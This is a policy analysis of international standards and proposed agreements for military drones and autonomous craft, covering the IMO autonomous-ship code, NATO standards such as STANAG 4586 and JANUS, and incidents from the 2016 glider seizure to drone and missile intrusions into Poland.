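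IMO plans to start drafting a binding version of the code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, so the timetable in the 2024 CNAS report no longer holds. Several delegations called the new dates unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. Governments first want a trial period to gain experience with the voluntary code. In May the working group ran out of time to plan the trial, and the committee put the task on the agenda for its December meeting.

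On collisions, the code mostly refers to COLREGS. A ship's navigation system should be able to act "in accordance with COLREG", in good time and without creating another intolerable danger. The code sets goals and largely leaves the numbers to designers and national authorities, so two programs that use different safe distances, like A's and B's above, could both satisfy it. Its testing paragraphs call for simulations and for tests of components and whole systems, but do not mention trials against another maker's software.

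The code is more helpful about breakdowns. Each ship has an "operational envelope", a description of the conditions it can handle. If it leaves the envelope, for instance by losing contact with its operators, it should enter a "fallback state" that its designers have chosen and tested beforehand to keep it from harming other ships. A merchant ship might stop, or hold a slow steady course. However, the provision on announcing a fallback state mentions only the ship's own crew and remote operators, so the captain of a nearby ship would have to guess from the ship's behaviour that it had entered one.

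Two other provisions would be useful between navies. Operators ashore should be able to communicate through the ship, so a foreign captain who radioed a drone could get an answer from a person. The ship should also keep records of its automated decisions for at least 30 days and give them to investigators on request. A navy willing to release these records could use them to answer a complaint at an INCSEA-style review.

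The code also requires a human master who can intervene in any mode of operation. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026), working from a late draft, doubts that a ship under such supervision can be fully autonomous as the code defines it. The contradiction may not matter much to a shipping company, since a ship that loses its master's supervision can slow down and wait. A naval drone built to keep operating when jamming cuts it off from its master could not meet this requirement, even if its owner wanted it to.

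### Could navies borrow it?

As in civil aviation, rivals write shipping standards together. China drafted the certificate forms for the autonomous-ship code, and Britain proposed amendments to them. Russia suggested changes to make the text clearer, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) describes the United States as a leader in the discussions since 2018. The talks did not require a summit and continued while relations between these governments were poor. Once a binding code exists, makers of navigation software will have to meet it to sell to shipping companies. Navies that buy from the same makers would probably get much of the same behaviour without signing an agreement.

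A navy could announce that its uncrewed craft follow COLREGS and publish the numbers the rules leave out, such as the angle at which the craft treat a meeting as head-on, the distance at which they act and how far they turn. Rivals' programmers could then use those figures. This could be enough for an ordinary meeting in open water, which is a coordination game that COLREGS have already settled.

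But a navy has a reason to keep some of those figures secret, because anyone who knows exactly when a drone gives way can use that to control its movements. A few fishing boats that kept approaching from its starboard side could force it out of a disputed area while obeying every rule. A navy could prevent this by letting its craft hold their course when they detect such a tactic, but then foreign captains could no longer count on them to give way.

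Merchant rules also omit much of what warships do near each other, such as the shadowing that INCSEA had to cover. They do not help either when a captain understands the rule and breaks it to make a point, as the Chinese destroyer appears to have done in the Taiwan Strait in 2023, because software that follows COLREGS would not have changed that captain's orders.

Although warships are exempt from the code, a navy can still adopt parts of it voluntarily. The best candidate is the fallback state. A navy could declare that any of its drone boats that lost contact would slow to five knots, hold a straight course and announce this on AIS. This would reveal little about how the boats fight, but the announcement, like any lost-link signal, would put them at risk of capture.

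## Standards for uncrewed systems inside alliances, and why rivals cannot simply adopt them

NATO members have their own standards for uncrewed craft that go much further than anything in civil shipping. NATO calls each standard a standardization agreement, or STANAG. Most have nothing to do with drones. For example, the August 2026 catalogue of Ukraine's Ministry of Defence includes standards for shipboard voltage, refuelling at sea and camouflage colours. STANAG 4586 covers the control of aerial drones. It helps allies by letting one country's operators fly another country's drone, but rivals would be reckless to give each other that control.

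### How STANAG 4586 works

Military drones have usually come with their own control stations, radio links and message formats. NATO's draft of the standard's third edition calls these "stovepipe" systems. A commander who wants pictures from another country's drone often has to wait while they pass through the drone's control station and then an analysis system.

The standard divides a control station into parts. A core system works the same way for every drone and gives the operator maps, displays and mission plans. A vehicle-specific module, which the drone's maker usually supplies, translates the core system's messages into the format that a particular drone expects. The module can sit on the ground or aboard the drone. A separate connection links the core system to headquarters.

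Suppose a Dutch operator takes over a Spanish drone and sends it to a new point. The core system puts the latitude, longitude and altitude into a standard message, and the module turns this into a command for the Spanish autopilot. The drone's reports on its position and condition come back the same way. Its video goes to headquarters in a format that other NATO standards define, so an analyst there can open it without Spanish software.

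Connecting ten types of drone to eight types of control station would take 80 translation modules if every pair were connected separately. Under the standard, makers need to write only ten, one for each type of drone. The real saving is smaller, because engineers may have to install and test each new module in every existing station. A drone that uses the standard messages directly, over a compatible radio link, needs no module on the ground. Kutta's sales page, *STANAG 4586 Interoperability*, advertises more than 30 modules that the company has developed, which suggests that many drones have needed one.

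The messages cover cameras, imaging radar, radio relays and "stores", a category that includes weapons. The standard defines five levels of access. The last column of the table is not part of the standard.

| Level | What a partner can do | What a rival could do with the same access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's sensor data indirectly | Learn what the drone saw, and how clearly |
| 2 | Receive the data directly from the drone | Learn this while the drone is still watching |
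| 3 | Control the sensors or other equipment it carries | Turn the camera away, or interfere with weapons |
| 4 | Fly the drone, except at launch and recovery | Divert it or crash it |
| 5 | Control launch and recovery | Land it at a base of its own |

These levels are independent. At Level 3, a frigate could aim a drone's camera while the owner keeps flying the drone. An owner can also let a partner monitor the drone without giving it any control.

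Two countries that follow the standard may still be unable to share a drone. Each can adopt it "in whole or in part", and a station that can read one drone's camera may not be able to read another's radar. According to NATO's draft, compliance alone "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability", since the standard does not cover operators' skills or procedures for using the drones. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, lists a later edition from April 2017.

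### Newer standards for sea and air

NATO has been writing a counterpart for sea drones, STANAG 4817, which covers everything from headquarters networks to the tasks an operator gives a single vehicle. In June 2025 the alliance set up a trial force in the Baltic, partly to test the draft. Drones there used the draft's message formats to report their positions and any craft they detected. The reports went to Mainsail, a NATO program that looks for unusual behaviour around undersea infrastructure. That October, Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO’s MUS jigsaw* (2025) described the standard as in the final stages of development but not yet ratified.

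Allies have many uncrewed systems to connect. Trials in Portugal in September 2026 involved 300 of them and representatives of 36 navies, according to NATO (2026). Lee (2026) argues in *Technological Sophistication of Drones and Required Interoperability* that AI is speeding up changes in drones and so increasing allies' need for interoperability.

STANAG 4811 is closer to what rivals would need. It sets minimum requirements for how well military drones detect and avoid other aircraft, so that they can share airspace with civil traffic. An airliner's crew has no access to NATO's networks, so a drone has to avoid the airliner without relying on them. The third edition took effect in August 2025, according to the blog post *NATO Promulgates Landmark Sense and Avoid Standard STANAG 4811* (2025). Anyone can download it for free, Unmanned Airspace reports, and NATO is using Britain's Protector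 drone to work out how to demonstrate compliance.

### Standards for behaviour

Most alliance standards specify how machines exchange messages but not what they do next. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), a study of the American armed forces, argues that this is not enough for autonomous systems. Human operators also coordinate through training and shared procedures. Two pilots who have learned the same tactics can usually work out which of them should attack first, even in a situation nobody planned for. Software has no such common background unless developers provide it, so CNAS wants "behavioral standards" as well.

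CNAS illustrates this with a hypothetical case set in 2035. A surveillance drone spots what looks like an enemy tank among trees, and a commander sends two loitering munitions from different manufacturers to inspect and destroy it. One classifies the target as an enemy tank, while the other, with equally high confidence, classifies it as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents a human from deciding, and the batteries are running low. The munitions may be able to exchange their assessments but still have no agreed way to choose between them.

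A behavioural standard would supply the missing rule, for example that one "friendly" assessment is enough to cancel a strike. It could also cover what CNAS calls "automatically deconflicting maneuver and fires", meaning that craft keep out of each other's paths and lines of fire without an operator arranging it. CNAS recommends that the services test different systems together and give their developers common simulation tools, to reveal incompatible behaviour before a war.

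The study opens with a fictional example, which can't show how often such failures would occur. Two months after CNAS published the study, two drone boats collided off California. That collision supports the study's call for joint testing better than it supports the argument about disagreements between machines.

Allies have not solved these problems among themselves. In *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, Yamada and Schaefer (2025) complain that each American service still follows its own technical framework and that international partners add more. They warn that air, sea and land systems might be unable to communicate in a crisis over Taiwan. Both are executives at companies that work on military autonomy (Booz Allen and Shield AI), and they declare a commercial interest in the subject. They want the Pentagon to standardise one layer, the messages that give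 autonomous systems tasks, and let companies compete in the layers above and below it.

There is independent evidence of the problem they complain about in Link 16, a network through which American and allied forces exchange tactical data. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, different services and types of equipment had trouble communicating because they had implemented its message standard differently. The custodians of the standard then removed the ambiguities, according to *The Role of Standards in Fostering Capability Evolution*, a RAND study by Schmid, Triezenberg and colleagues (2022). Rivals could not find such faults by fighting on the same side, as these allies did, so they would have to find them in joint tests or in an incident.

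NATO is trying to speed up its work on standards, and one of its generals, Dominique Luzeaux, said in June 2026 that it had changed its approach (Peniston, 2026, *NATO has 'changed a lot' in four years, transformation leader says*). It is also looking to AI to connect different command systems, which might be faster than waiting for its standards committees (Shephard, *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement*). Automatic translation between systems may be good enough for building a shared map. It would be a poor substitute for an agreed signal between rivals, because a warship's captain needs to know exactly what "lost control" means before deciding whether to fire.

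### Why rivals can't use the same standards

The text of STANAG 4586 is public. NATO marked the draft unclassified, and a French defence ministry website hosts it. A Chinese company could build a control station from the published standard, but the station could not fly a NATO drone because the company would lack the encryption keys. The standard leaves encryption to other NATO bodies.

Adopting the standard would therefore give rivals either too much access to each other's systems or none. If they shared keys, each could read the other's sensor data and perhaps take over its craft. They cannot share the codes for identifying friend or foe for the same reason. If they kept their keys private, their drones could not exchange messages even though they used the same message formats.

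Even read-only access would reveal a lot. A drone's video shows how sharp its camera is and where its operators pointed it. The messages in the Baltic trial listed craft that the drones had detected. A Russian officer who received them could see which submarines NATO's sensors had found. By comparing the list with the real positions of Russian submarines, the officer could also work out which ones the sensors had missed.

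Some alliance standards are partly secret. Ukraine's catalogue publicly lists the title of a classified supplement to the operating procedures for Link 16 and several older data links.

Rules of behaviour carry a different risk, because an enemy who knows a rule can exploit it without breaking any encryption. Suppose CNAS's two munitions follow the rule that one "friendly" assessment cancels the strike. An enemy who knows this needs to fool only one munition, perhaps by painting a friendly marking on the side of the tank which that munition will see. The same trick would fail if either munition could attack on its own assessment, but then a mistake by one could kill friendly soldiers. Allies therefore have good reason to keep such rules secret. Rules for keeping craft apart are safer to publish, since they needn't reveal when a craft will shoot.

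If Russia and China adopted STANAG 4586, they would also be accepting rules that their main rivals could rewrite. NATO's members decide on amendments, and the draft names a US Navy official as custodian. China helped to write the code for autonomous merchant ships, but it would have no say in this standard. The standard's stated purpose is to "significantly enhance the war fighting capability of the forces".

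China has its own military standards, the GJB series, and Russia has the GOST RV series. Little is public about how their military drones and control stations exchange data, so outsiders cannot compare their formats with NATO's in detail. Neither government is likely to publish its formats just to allow a comparison. A standard for avoiding accidents would not need this information, because it could leave each side's internal links unchanged.

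### JANUS

NATO already has an underwater communication standard meant for outsiders as well as allies. Radio hardly travels through seawater, so submarines and underwater drones communicate by sound, using acoustic modems. Manufacturers long used their own formats, so devices from different makers usually could not communicate. NATO's maritime research centre in La Spezia, Italy, spent about ten years developing a common format called JANUS. According to NATO, all the allies recognised it as a NATO standard on 24 March 2017. The specification is public, so anyone can build a JANUS transmitter or receiver.

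Borden explains in *Janus* that JANUS sends data by frequency hopping, in which each symbol has its own position in time and frequency. This helps with sound echoes off the surface and the seabed, because the receiver is already listening at another frequency by the time an echo of one symbol arrives.

A message starts with a pattern that lets the receiver recognise it. The bits after that include a code for the type of message, and bits 31 to 56 carry the content. Those 26 bits can take about 67 million values. If a drone used them only for its position, they could place it within a square of ocean about 2.3 kilometres across. Messages with more content need extra data.

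Popoto Modem's *JANUS Messages*, a manufacturer's manual, gives examples of three types:

- An emergency message can contain a craft's nationality, position, depth, speed and heading. It can also describe conditions inside a disabled submarine. One sample reports 43 survivors and the levels of oxygen, carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide.
- An underwater version of AIS lists one or more craft with their identity numbers, types, positions, depths, speeds and headings. It also has a field for navigational status, such as "under way, using engine".
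- A general type carries short texts and can include a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect errors.

The Portuguese Navy has worked with the research centre on using JANUS to tell submarines where nearby ships are. Submarines usually have to surface and use radio to get this information. Rands reports in *NATO exercise explores unmanned and underwater connectivity* that surface and underwater craft used JANUS to form a network in a 2019 exercise off Portugal. Universities and companies have also tested JANUS at sea. Marine Technology News describes its purpose as providing "a baseline common denominator" for underwater communication.

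NATO says that JANUS could connect "military and civilian, NATO and non-NATO devices" if the world adopted it, but the users NATO names are an allied navy and its research partners. JANUS shows that a military alliance is willing to publish a protocol that rivals could use, but not yet that rival navies would use it with each other.

Rival navies would have reasons to hesitate before adopting JANUS. Submarines survive by staying quiet, and anyone listening can locate a craft that broadcasts its presence. The research centre that developed JANUS also works on finding submarines. John Potter, one of its scientists, told Lundquist, a retired US Navy captain, that navies would eventually be able to deploy secret networks of small robots to track enemy submarines and, if necessary, attack them. A Russian or Chinese admiral might wonder why his own drones should broadcast their presence when those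 robots would not.

False messages are another problem. The review *Underwater and Air-Water Wireless Communication* (2022) lists several ways to detect them, including measuring the direction a sound comes from. *Location-based Physical Layer Authentication in Underwater Acoustic Communication Networks* (2023), which NATO partly funded, likewise uses the sender's location. A drone could apply the same idea to a stranger by checking whether the sound comes from the position given in the message, but this would not expose a craft that gives its true position and lies about its nationality.

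A rival could also send false reports of a few craft to drive away a drone that keeps its distance from others. The drone would need to check such reports with its own sonar where it can. The open receiver should be able to give the drone information about what else is in the water, but not pass it commands.

Within these limits, JANUS is a reasonable model for a small open layer beside closed military ones. Potter expected modems to handle several protocols and choose the best one for each situation. He admitted that JANUS, which is simple and slow, might be the worst choice for two devices that shared another protocol. Two allied drones would therefore use their own fast encrypted link, and a drone that met an unfamiliar system would switch to JANUS. Military aircraft do much the same when they carry both a civil transponder and coded identification equipment.

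JANUS also has room for new types of message, a feature that Schmid and colleagues found helped military standards develop. Rivals could add a message for accidents without changing the rest of the standard. "I have aborted my mission and am surfacing" would probably be more useful to a nearby submarine's crew than a copy of aviation's lost-link code, because an underwater drone is out of contact with its operators for much of the time anyway. If the American drone that China seized in 2016 had been broadcasting its identity, the Chinese crew would have found it harder to claim that they were removing an unknown hazard, though they could still have taken it.

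JANUS has no rule of behaviour, so exchanging positions and depths doesn't settle which of two drones should move. The drones could use a tie-break like the one in TCAS, based on the identity numbers they already send. The drone with the higher number would go up, and the other would go down.

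## Four incidents that existing rules did not prevent

A tie-break between two drones works only if both sides want to avoid a collision, which has often been in doubt in real incidents with uncrewed craft. Between 2016 and 2025, a Chinese crew took an American underwater drone out of the sea, an Indian missile landed in Pakistan, a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea, and Russian drones flew into Poland. Existing rules did not prevent these incidents, but none of them started a war.

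Four incidents can't show how often rules fail, because encounters that end without trouble rarely make the news. Most of the public facts about these four come from governments arguing their own side. None of the incidents was a clash between two autonomous systems, so they are better evidence of how governments react to an uncrewed craft than of how two such systems would react to each other.

### The glider in the South China Sea, December 2016

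On 15 December 2016 the American survey ship USNS Bowditch was trying to recover two underwater drones about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and took one first, according to Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*. The drone was a glider that measures water temperature, saltiness and the speed of sound in water. The Pentagon's statement, printed in Small Wars Journal's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016), calls the glider unclassified, but such data are useful for finding or hiding submarines.

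China's defence ministry said its ship had found a piece of "unidentified equipment", checked it in case it endangered shipping, and only then discovered that it was an American drone, Blanchard reported for Reuters. *Chinese Navy Ship Seizes U.S. Navy Drone* (The Maritime Executive, 2016) quotes an American official as saying the glider was clearly marked in English. Even if the crew could not read the markings from a distance, the Bowditch was close enough for her sailors to watch the boat take the glider, so the Chinese officers can hardly have thought it belonged to nobody. The seizure was almost certainly deliberate, though it is unclear whether anyone above the ship's captain ordered it.

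The Americans held that the glider had sovereign immunity, meaning other states may not seize it. Under the 2014 US–Chinese memorandum, neither side should salvage the other's military vessels without consent. But Shugart (2024) notes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the memorandum's definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships. It was just as doubtful whether CUES covered a glider. According to *United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone* (2017), an article in an international law journal, the seizure took place outside the "nine-dash line" that marks China's claims in the South China Sea, and no Chinese statement asserted jurisdiction there. A foreign ministry spokeswoman complained instead about American "close-in reconnaissance" in general, and told a reporter to ask the US military what the drone had been doing.

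The next day, Washington demanded the glider back through what the Pentagon called "government-to-government channels". By 17 December the Chinese ministry was discussing its return and accusing the Americans of "hyping up" the matter. Washington Free Beacon's *China Returns Undersea Drone as U.S. Slams 'Unlawful' Seizure* reports that both ministries confirmed the handover in statements on the following Monday night and Tuesday, and that the Pentagon had used military as well as diplomatic channels. Nobody had been hurt, and the Americans had lost nothing secret. China's claim that the glider was a hazard to shipping, whether or not anyone believed it, also let Beijing return it without admitting wrongdoing.

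### The Indian missile in Pakistan, March 2022

The BrahMos is a cruise missile, not an autonomous craft that patrols and manoeuvres around others. But when India fired one by accident on 9 March 2022, nobody was aboard to explain what had happened, and Pakistani officers had to judge from its flight whether the launch was deliberate. They would face the same problem with a drone that had lost its control link, though they would have more time to think.

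Pakistan's air defence centre picked up a fast object inside India at 6.43 pm, according to the military statement reproduced in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022). CASS, a Pakistani think tank, gives the rest of the Pakistani account. The missile flew 70 to 80 kilometres within India, turned suddenly towards the border, and travelled 124 kilometres into Pakistan at 40,000 feet and up to three times the speed of sound. At that top speed, the flight over Pakistan would have lasted about two minutes and twenty seconds. The missile came down at Mian Channu in Punjab, where it damaged some civilian property but killed nobody.

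The missile carried no warhead, as Kimball notes in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, but the Pakistanis could not have known that from radar. The people who launched it presumably knew within seconds that something had gone wrong, though the news may have taken longer to reach Delhi. Pakistan's military described the intrusion at a press conference the day after the launch, according to The Friday Times (2022). India acknowledged the launch only on 11 March, in the statement that DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) quotes. By then Pakistan had summoned India's envoy to protest, the South China Morning Post (2022) reports.

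The two countries had agreed in 2005 to warn each other before testing ballistic missiles. The agreement did not cover cruise missiles, and nobody can give advance notice of an accident. Their armies also have a hotline. It is not clear whether anyone used it that evening, but India mentioned no earlier call in its three-paragraph statement.

India at first blamed a "technical malfunction" during maintenance. In August the Indian government dismissed three officers, whom the air force held primarily responsible, according to Janes (2022). One of them challenged his dismissal in court, where a government lawyer told the judges that the accident "could have led to a situation of war", as The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports. The lawyer was defending the dismissal and so had good reason to make the mistake sound grave. Still, India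 did little to keep the situation calm. Pakistan held its fire without an explanation, after a single missile that hit no military target, at a time when tensions between the two had eased. If the missile had landed on an air base during a crisis over Kashmir, Pakistan would have found it much harder to hold back through two days of silence from India.

### The drone over the Black Sea, March 2023

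Early on 14 March 2023, southwest of Crimea, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large surveillance drone that can also carry weapons. American officers said the fighters had dumped fuel on the drone and flown in front of it several times before one of them struck its propeller. The drone's operators had to bring it down in the sea, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023). Russia's defence ministry said the drone had manoeuvred sharply and crashed, and denied that the fighters had touched it. Sources also disagreed about the location, placing it either 60 or 120 kilometres from Sevastopol, according to *Russian attack on US drone. Day 384 of the war* (2023) by OSW, a Polish think tank.

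On the American account, the pilots harassed the drone deliberately but probably hit it by accident. Defense-Aerospace reports that an American military official who had seen video of the encounter said the contact "was not a controlled tap" and the pilot had tried to pull away. General James Hecker, who commanded US air forces in Europe, said the collision nearly caused both aircraft to crash, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). A pilot who wanted to destroy a Reaper had safer ways to do it. If the United States had retaliated, it would have been hard to say whether the collision made the escalation accidental or the harassment made it inadvertent.

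Pilots have a general duty to keep clear of other aircraft. Shugart writes that the fuel dumping and the passes in front of the drone would also have violated INCSEA if the Reaper had carried a crew.

Both sides knew what was happening. The Russian pilots could see what they were intercepting, and the American operators knew within moments that they had lost their propeller. Washington made the collision public late that afternoon and summoned the Russian ambassador, who called it a "provocation". The two defence ministers spoke by phone the next day. Two days after that, Russia's minister, Sergei Shoigu, gave the pilots state awards, according to the Wikipedia article *2023 Black Sea drone incident*. Moscow may have only wanted to back its airmen in public, but other pilots probably took the awards as approval of such flying.

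The United States lost an aircraft and responded only with protests. Shugart thinks uncrewed systems may reduce the pressure to escalate in this way, because a government can lose one without having to avenge anybody. The absence of a crew may also have encouraged the pilots to fly so close. Both effects are plausible, and a single incident can't show which is stronger.

### The drones over Poland, September 2025

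On the night of 9 September 2025, during a Russian attack on Ukraine, Poland detected 19 drone incursions into its airspace. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that Polish and allied forces had shot down at least three drones, according to EBU's *Disinformation floods social media as Russian drones invade Polish airspace* (2025). Polish and Dutch aircraft and German Patriot batteries took part, Michigan Public (2025) reports. The wreckage was Russian and probably came from Gerberas, drones that can carry explosives or act as decoys, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*.

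The three governments gave different accounts of the incident. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, called it an attack on the territory of Poland, NATO and the European Union. Russia denied targeting Poland. Its defence ministry argued that the drones could fly no farther than 700 kilometres, and offered to consult its Polish counterpart, OSW reports. Belarus, Russia's ally, said jamming by both sides in the war had thrown some of the drones off course.

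The nineteen incursions do not by themselves prove intent. That many separate faults would be unlikely, but jamming can mislead a whole wave of drones at once. Russia's point about range also proves little, since the wreckage was in Poland. Whether the flight was deliberate, accidental or a mixture of the two remains unsettled. Existing rules clearly barred foreign military aircraft from entering a country's airspace without permission. A 1989 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set out a procedure for aircraft that stray over a border, but Poland was not a party to it.

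General Pavel Muraveiko, the chief of the Belarusian General Staff, said that his forces had tracked the stray drones that night, shot some of them down, and warned their Polish and Lithuanian counterparts about others that were approaching (Pozirk, *Belarus says it alerted Poland, shot down some of stray drones*). He said the warning had allowed the Poles to "respond quickly" (Stezhensky, 2025, *Belarus says it 'warned' Poland of drone activity during Russian strike*). Belarus had an obvious interest in presenting the incursion as an accident, and a warning supports that version. But the claim would have been foolish to invent, since the Polish officers on the other end could have denied it.

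The Wikipedia article *2025 Russian drone incursion into Poland* reports that Poland asked its allies for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, and that the alliance launched Operation Eastern Sentry on 12 September. The UN secretary-general warned of a "real risk" that the war would spread, according to DW (2025). It did not spread that week. NATO's pilots had fired only at drones over allied territory and had killed no Russians. Moscow had also suggested that its drones could not have flown that far, so it could not credibly object to losing them.

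### Encounters in 2026

Several encounters in 2026 came closer to a meeting between machines than the four above, but none is documented well enough to replace them. On 12 September a Ukrainian drone boat sank a Russian one. *World's First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success* (Sutton, 2026) describes this as the first combat between two naval drones. *First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim that its boat used a machine gun. It is unclear how far software rather than a remote operator controlled either boat. The two countries were at war, so the sinking was not an accident that a standard could have prevented.

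The same is true of the Gulf, where the United States and Iran have been fighting. On 10 September Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit an American Saildrone, a wind-powered surveillance vessel, at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz, according to Naval Today's *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports* (2026). In December they claimed to have broken into the controls of another American drone boat, a Corsair, and steered it ashore. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Claims to Have Captured a Saronic Corsair Sea Drone* (2026) considers this unlikely because the control link would be heavily encrypted. It suspects that the boat broke down and drifted or that the Iranians captured it physically, but a beached boat would look much the same in all three cases.

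Latvia was not at war when a drone briefly crossed its eastern border at night on 27 November. Latvian forces launched an interceptor drone, and NATO fighters scrambled. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that the interceptor returned to its launch site and that the military could not say where the intruding drone had come from or whether anything had destroyed it. Estonia also sounded an alert that morning, after reports of a Ukrainian drone attack on Russia's Leningrad region, so the Latvians may have been chasing a Russian drone or a stray one from a friendly country.

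The best comparison with the BrahMos incident came a week earlier, on the night of 20 November, when three Russian missiles fell in southeastern Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Poland's defence minister at first described them as two missiles and a jet-powered drone. Experts took until about 22 November to establish that all three were X-101 cruise missiles, according to Meduza's *All three ‘flying objects’ that fell in Poland* (2026). The minister called the intrusion a "provocation", according to The Moscow Times' *Poland Condemns Russian 'Provocation' After 3 Airspace Violations* (2026), and Tusk also rejected the claim that it was an accident, according to YAC News' *Russian missiles hit Poland again, Tusk rejects any accident* (2026). Kommersant's *Посол России отверг обвинения в причастности Москвы к падению ракет в Польше* (2026) reports that Russia's ambassador, whom Warsaw had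 summoned, denied that Moscow was involved. Moscow then accused Poland of "stoking anti-Russian sentiment" (Notes From Poland's *Russia denies its missiles hit Poland* (2026)).

India's late admission gave Pakistan some reason to treat the incident as an accident. Russia issued a denial, and its quarrel with Poland grew. NATO held an emergency meeting and agreed to send an early-warning aircraft. On 3 December the Kremlin's spokesman threatened a "symmetrical" response to the interception of Russian missiles over Ukraine, according to Euronews' *Песков пригрозил ответом на перехват российских ракет над Украиной* (2026). The comparison is imperfect, because Poland had seen many earlier intrusions and India was not bombing one of Pakistan's neighbours at the time. An admission from Moscow might not have satisfied Warsaw, but without one, Polish officials had little reason to consider an accident.

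### What a shared standard would have changed

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each measure could have helped in the four main cases.

| Incident | Status signal | Rule of behaviour | Incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider, 2016 | Little: the owner's ship was in plain view | Some: an explicit ban on picking up drones would have removed a loophole | Little more: existing channels got the glider back within days |
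| BrahMos, 2022 | Little: the flight over Pakistan took about two minutes | Little: no manoeuvre was available | Much: India took two days to explain |
| MQ-9, 2023 | None: the pilots could see the drone | Little: they were already ignoring the duty to keep clear | Little: the two sides disagreed about what had happened |
| Drones in Poland, 2025 | Little in wartime, even if the drones were lost | Little if jamming had hidden their position from them | Some: Russia could have warned Poland itself |

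Status signals are a poor remedy for these incidents. The Chinese ministry itself said that its sailors worked out whose glider they had, yet China kept it for several days. In the Polish case, a lost-link signal might have helped radar operators tell a stray from an attacker, but Ukraine's gunners would have received it too, and a Russian drone that broadcast its position on the way to Ukraine would soon be shot down. Gerberas also serve as decoys, meant to make air defences mistake them for something more dangerous, so whoever sends them would not want them to transmit their true identity.

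Extending the existing rules to uncrewed craft would have had a modest effect. If INCSEA had clearly covered the Reaper, American officers could have taken their video to the annual review, and the Russian side would have lost one legal argument. That might restrain a careless pilot, but it would do much less to restrain pilots whose minister rewards them with medals. Shugart accepts that such measures help states coordinate when they want to avoid a conflict but don't stop a state that has decided to escalate.

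Late on 23 November 2026, a Russian drone entered Poland, and the Polish command gave permission to shoot it down. The drone then turned east, and the command decided not to fire because of the danger to people below, according to ABC News' *Russian drone flies into Poland during overnight strikes on Ukraine, Warsaw says* (2026). Nobody outside Russia knows whether the turn was a correction, part of the planned route or luck, but it reduced the threat in a way that everyone watching the radar could understand, with no message to authenticate. Rivals could agree that an aircraft that strays into another country will turn back by the shortest route, and that the defender will hold fire while it does so. However, a jammed drone might not know that it had crossed a border, and an attacker could pretend to leave and then turn round again.

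Only the BrahMos accident clearly supports an incident channel. No call could have reached a Pakistani commander before the missile landed, but an Indian officer could have used the hotline within the hour to say that one missile had launched without orders, that it carried no warhead, and that no others would follow. The Pakistanis could not have verified the first two statements from their radar, but they could have checked the third by waiting. The officer should not have tried to explain the cause. India first publicly blamed a malfunction, and by August its air force was blaming three officers. If India had given the wrong cause that evening and corrected it later, Pakistan might have begun to doubt the rest of the message.

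In Poland, early notice of the drones reportedly came from Belarus, which had not launched them. Belarusian officers could report the positions and headings their radars showed, which are useful to an air defence commander even if he distrusts the source. They could not reliably say what Moscow had intended. A Russian officer could have told Warsaw which targets the drones had been programmed to reach, but only by admitting that the drones were Russian.

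## Proposals for an agreement on autonomous systems, and how they fared in wargames

After incidents like these, governments argue over texts that mention uncrewed craft in passing or not at all. Since 2021 a few specialists have proposed rules designed for such craft. In January 2021 Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre of CNAS described an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would do for autonomous craft roughly what INCSEA did for American and Soviet warships. They included it in a long list of possible measures for military AI, offered for discussion without endorsing any of them.

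### The autonomous incidents agreement

Horowitz and Scharre used INCSEA and prize law as models. Prize law began in the twelfth century, and European states developed it from the fifteenth to the nineteenth. It set out which ships captains could attack in wartime, what markings to look for, when they could seize cargo and how they had to treat a captured crew. A captain weeks from home could not ask his king what to do, so the king had to decide before the captain sailed. A government faces much the same problem when it sends an autonomous craft into waters where a rival may jam its control link.

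The agreement would have to be in writing so that everyone knew what to expect, but it need not be legally binding. Besides setting rules of behaviour, it could require states to tell each other before sending autonomous craft into disputed areas, and it could give officers a hotline to ask about craft acting strangely.

Horowitz and Scharre wanted rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking, and they took their examples from the laws of war. An army that kills prisoners makes its own job harder, because enemy soldiers who expect to be killed if they surrender will fight to the end. An army that fakes surrenders will find that the enemy stops accepting real ones. The rule that two craft meeting head-on both turn to starboard is also of this kind, unlike a rule about who must leave disputed waters.

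They also suggested that a state could unilaterally announce that its autonomous craft would never fire first but would return fire. If every state did the same, and every craft recognised attacks correctly, no craft would start a fight. But a patrol boat's software might mistake a warning shot for an attack and fire at the ship responsible. If that ship's escorts followed the same rule, they would fire back, and the two navies would be fighting even though both had followed the rule. Requiring the boat to withdraw and call for instructions would avoid this, although the navy would probably lose more boats.

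There was some interest in China. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, the Chinese officer who had welcomed the 2014 memorandum, published an article in favour of confidence-building measures with the United States, including measures on military AI. He cited INCSEA as an example.

Lauren Kahn's *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023) deals more with what happens after an accident. Kahn considers accidents with autonomous systems inevitable and notes that states have no established protocol for them. She wants a framework for states to use when one happens, with ways out of a conflict that neither side wants. Such a framework could have helped in March 2022, when India took two days to explain its stray missile to Pakistan.

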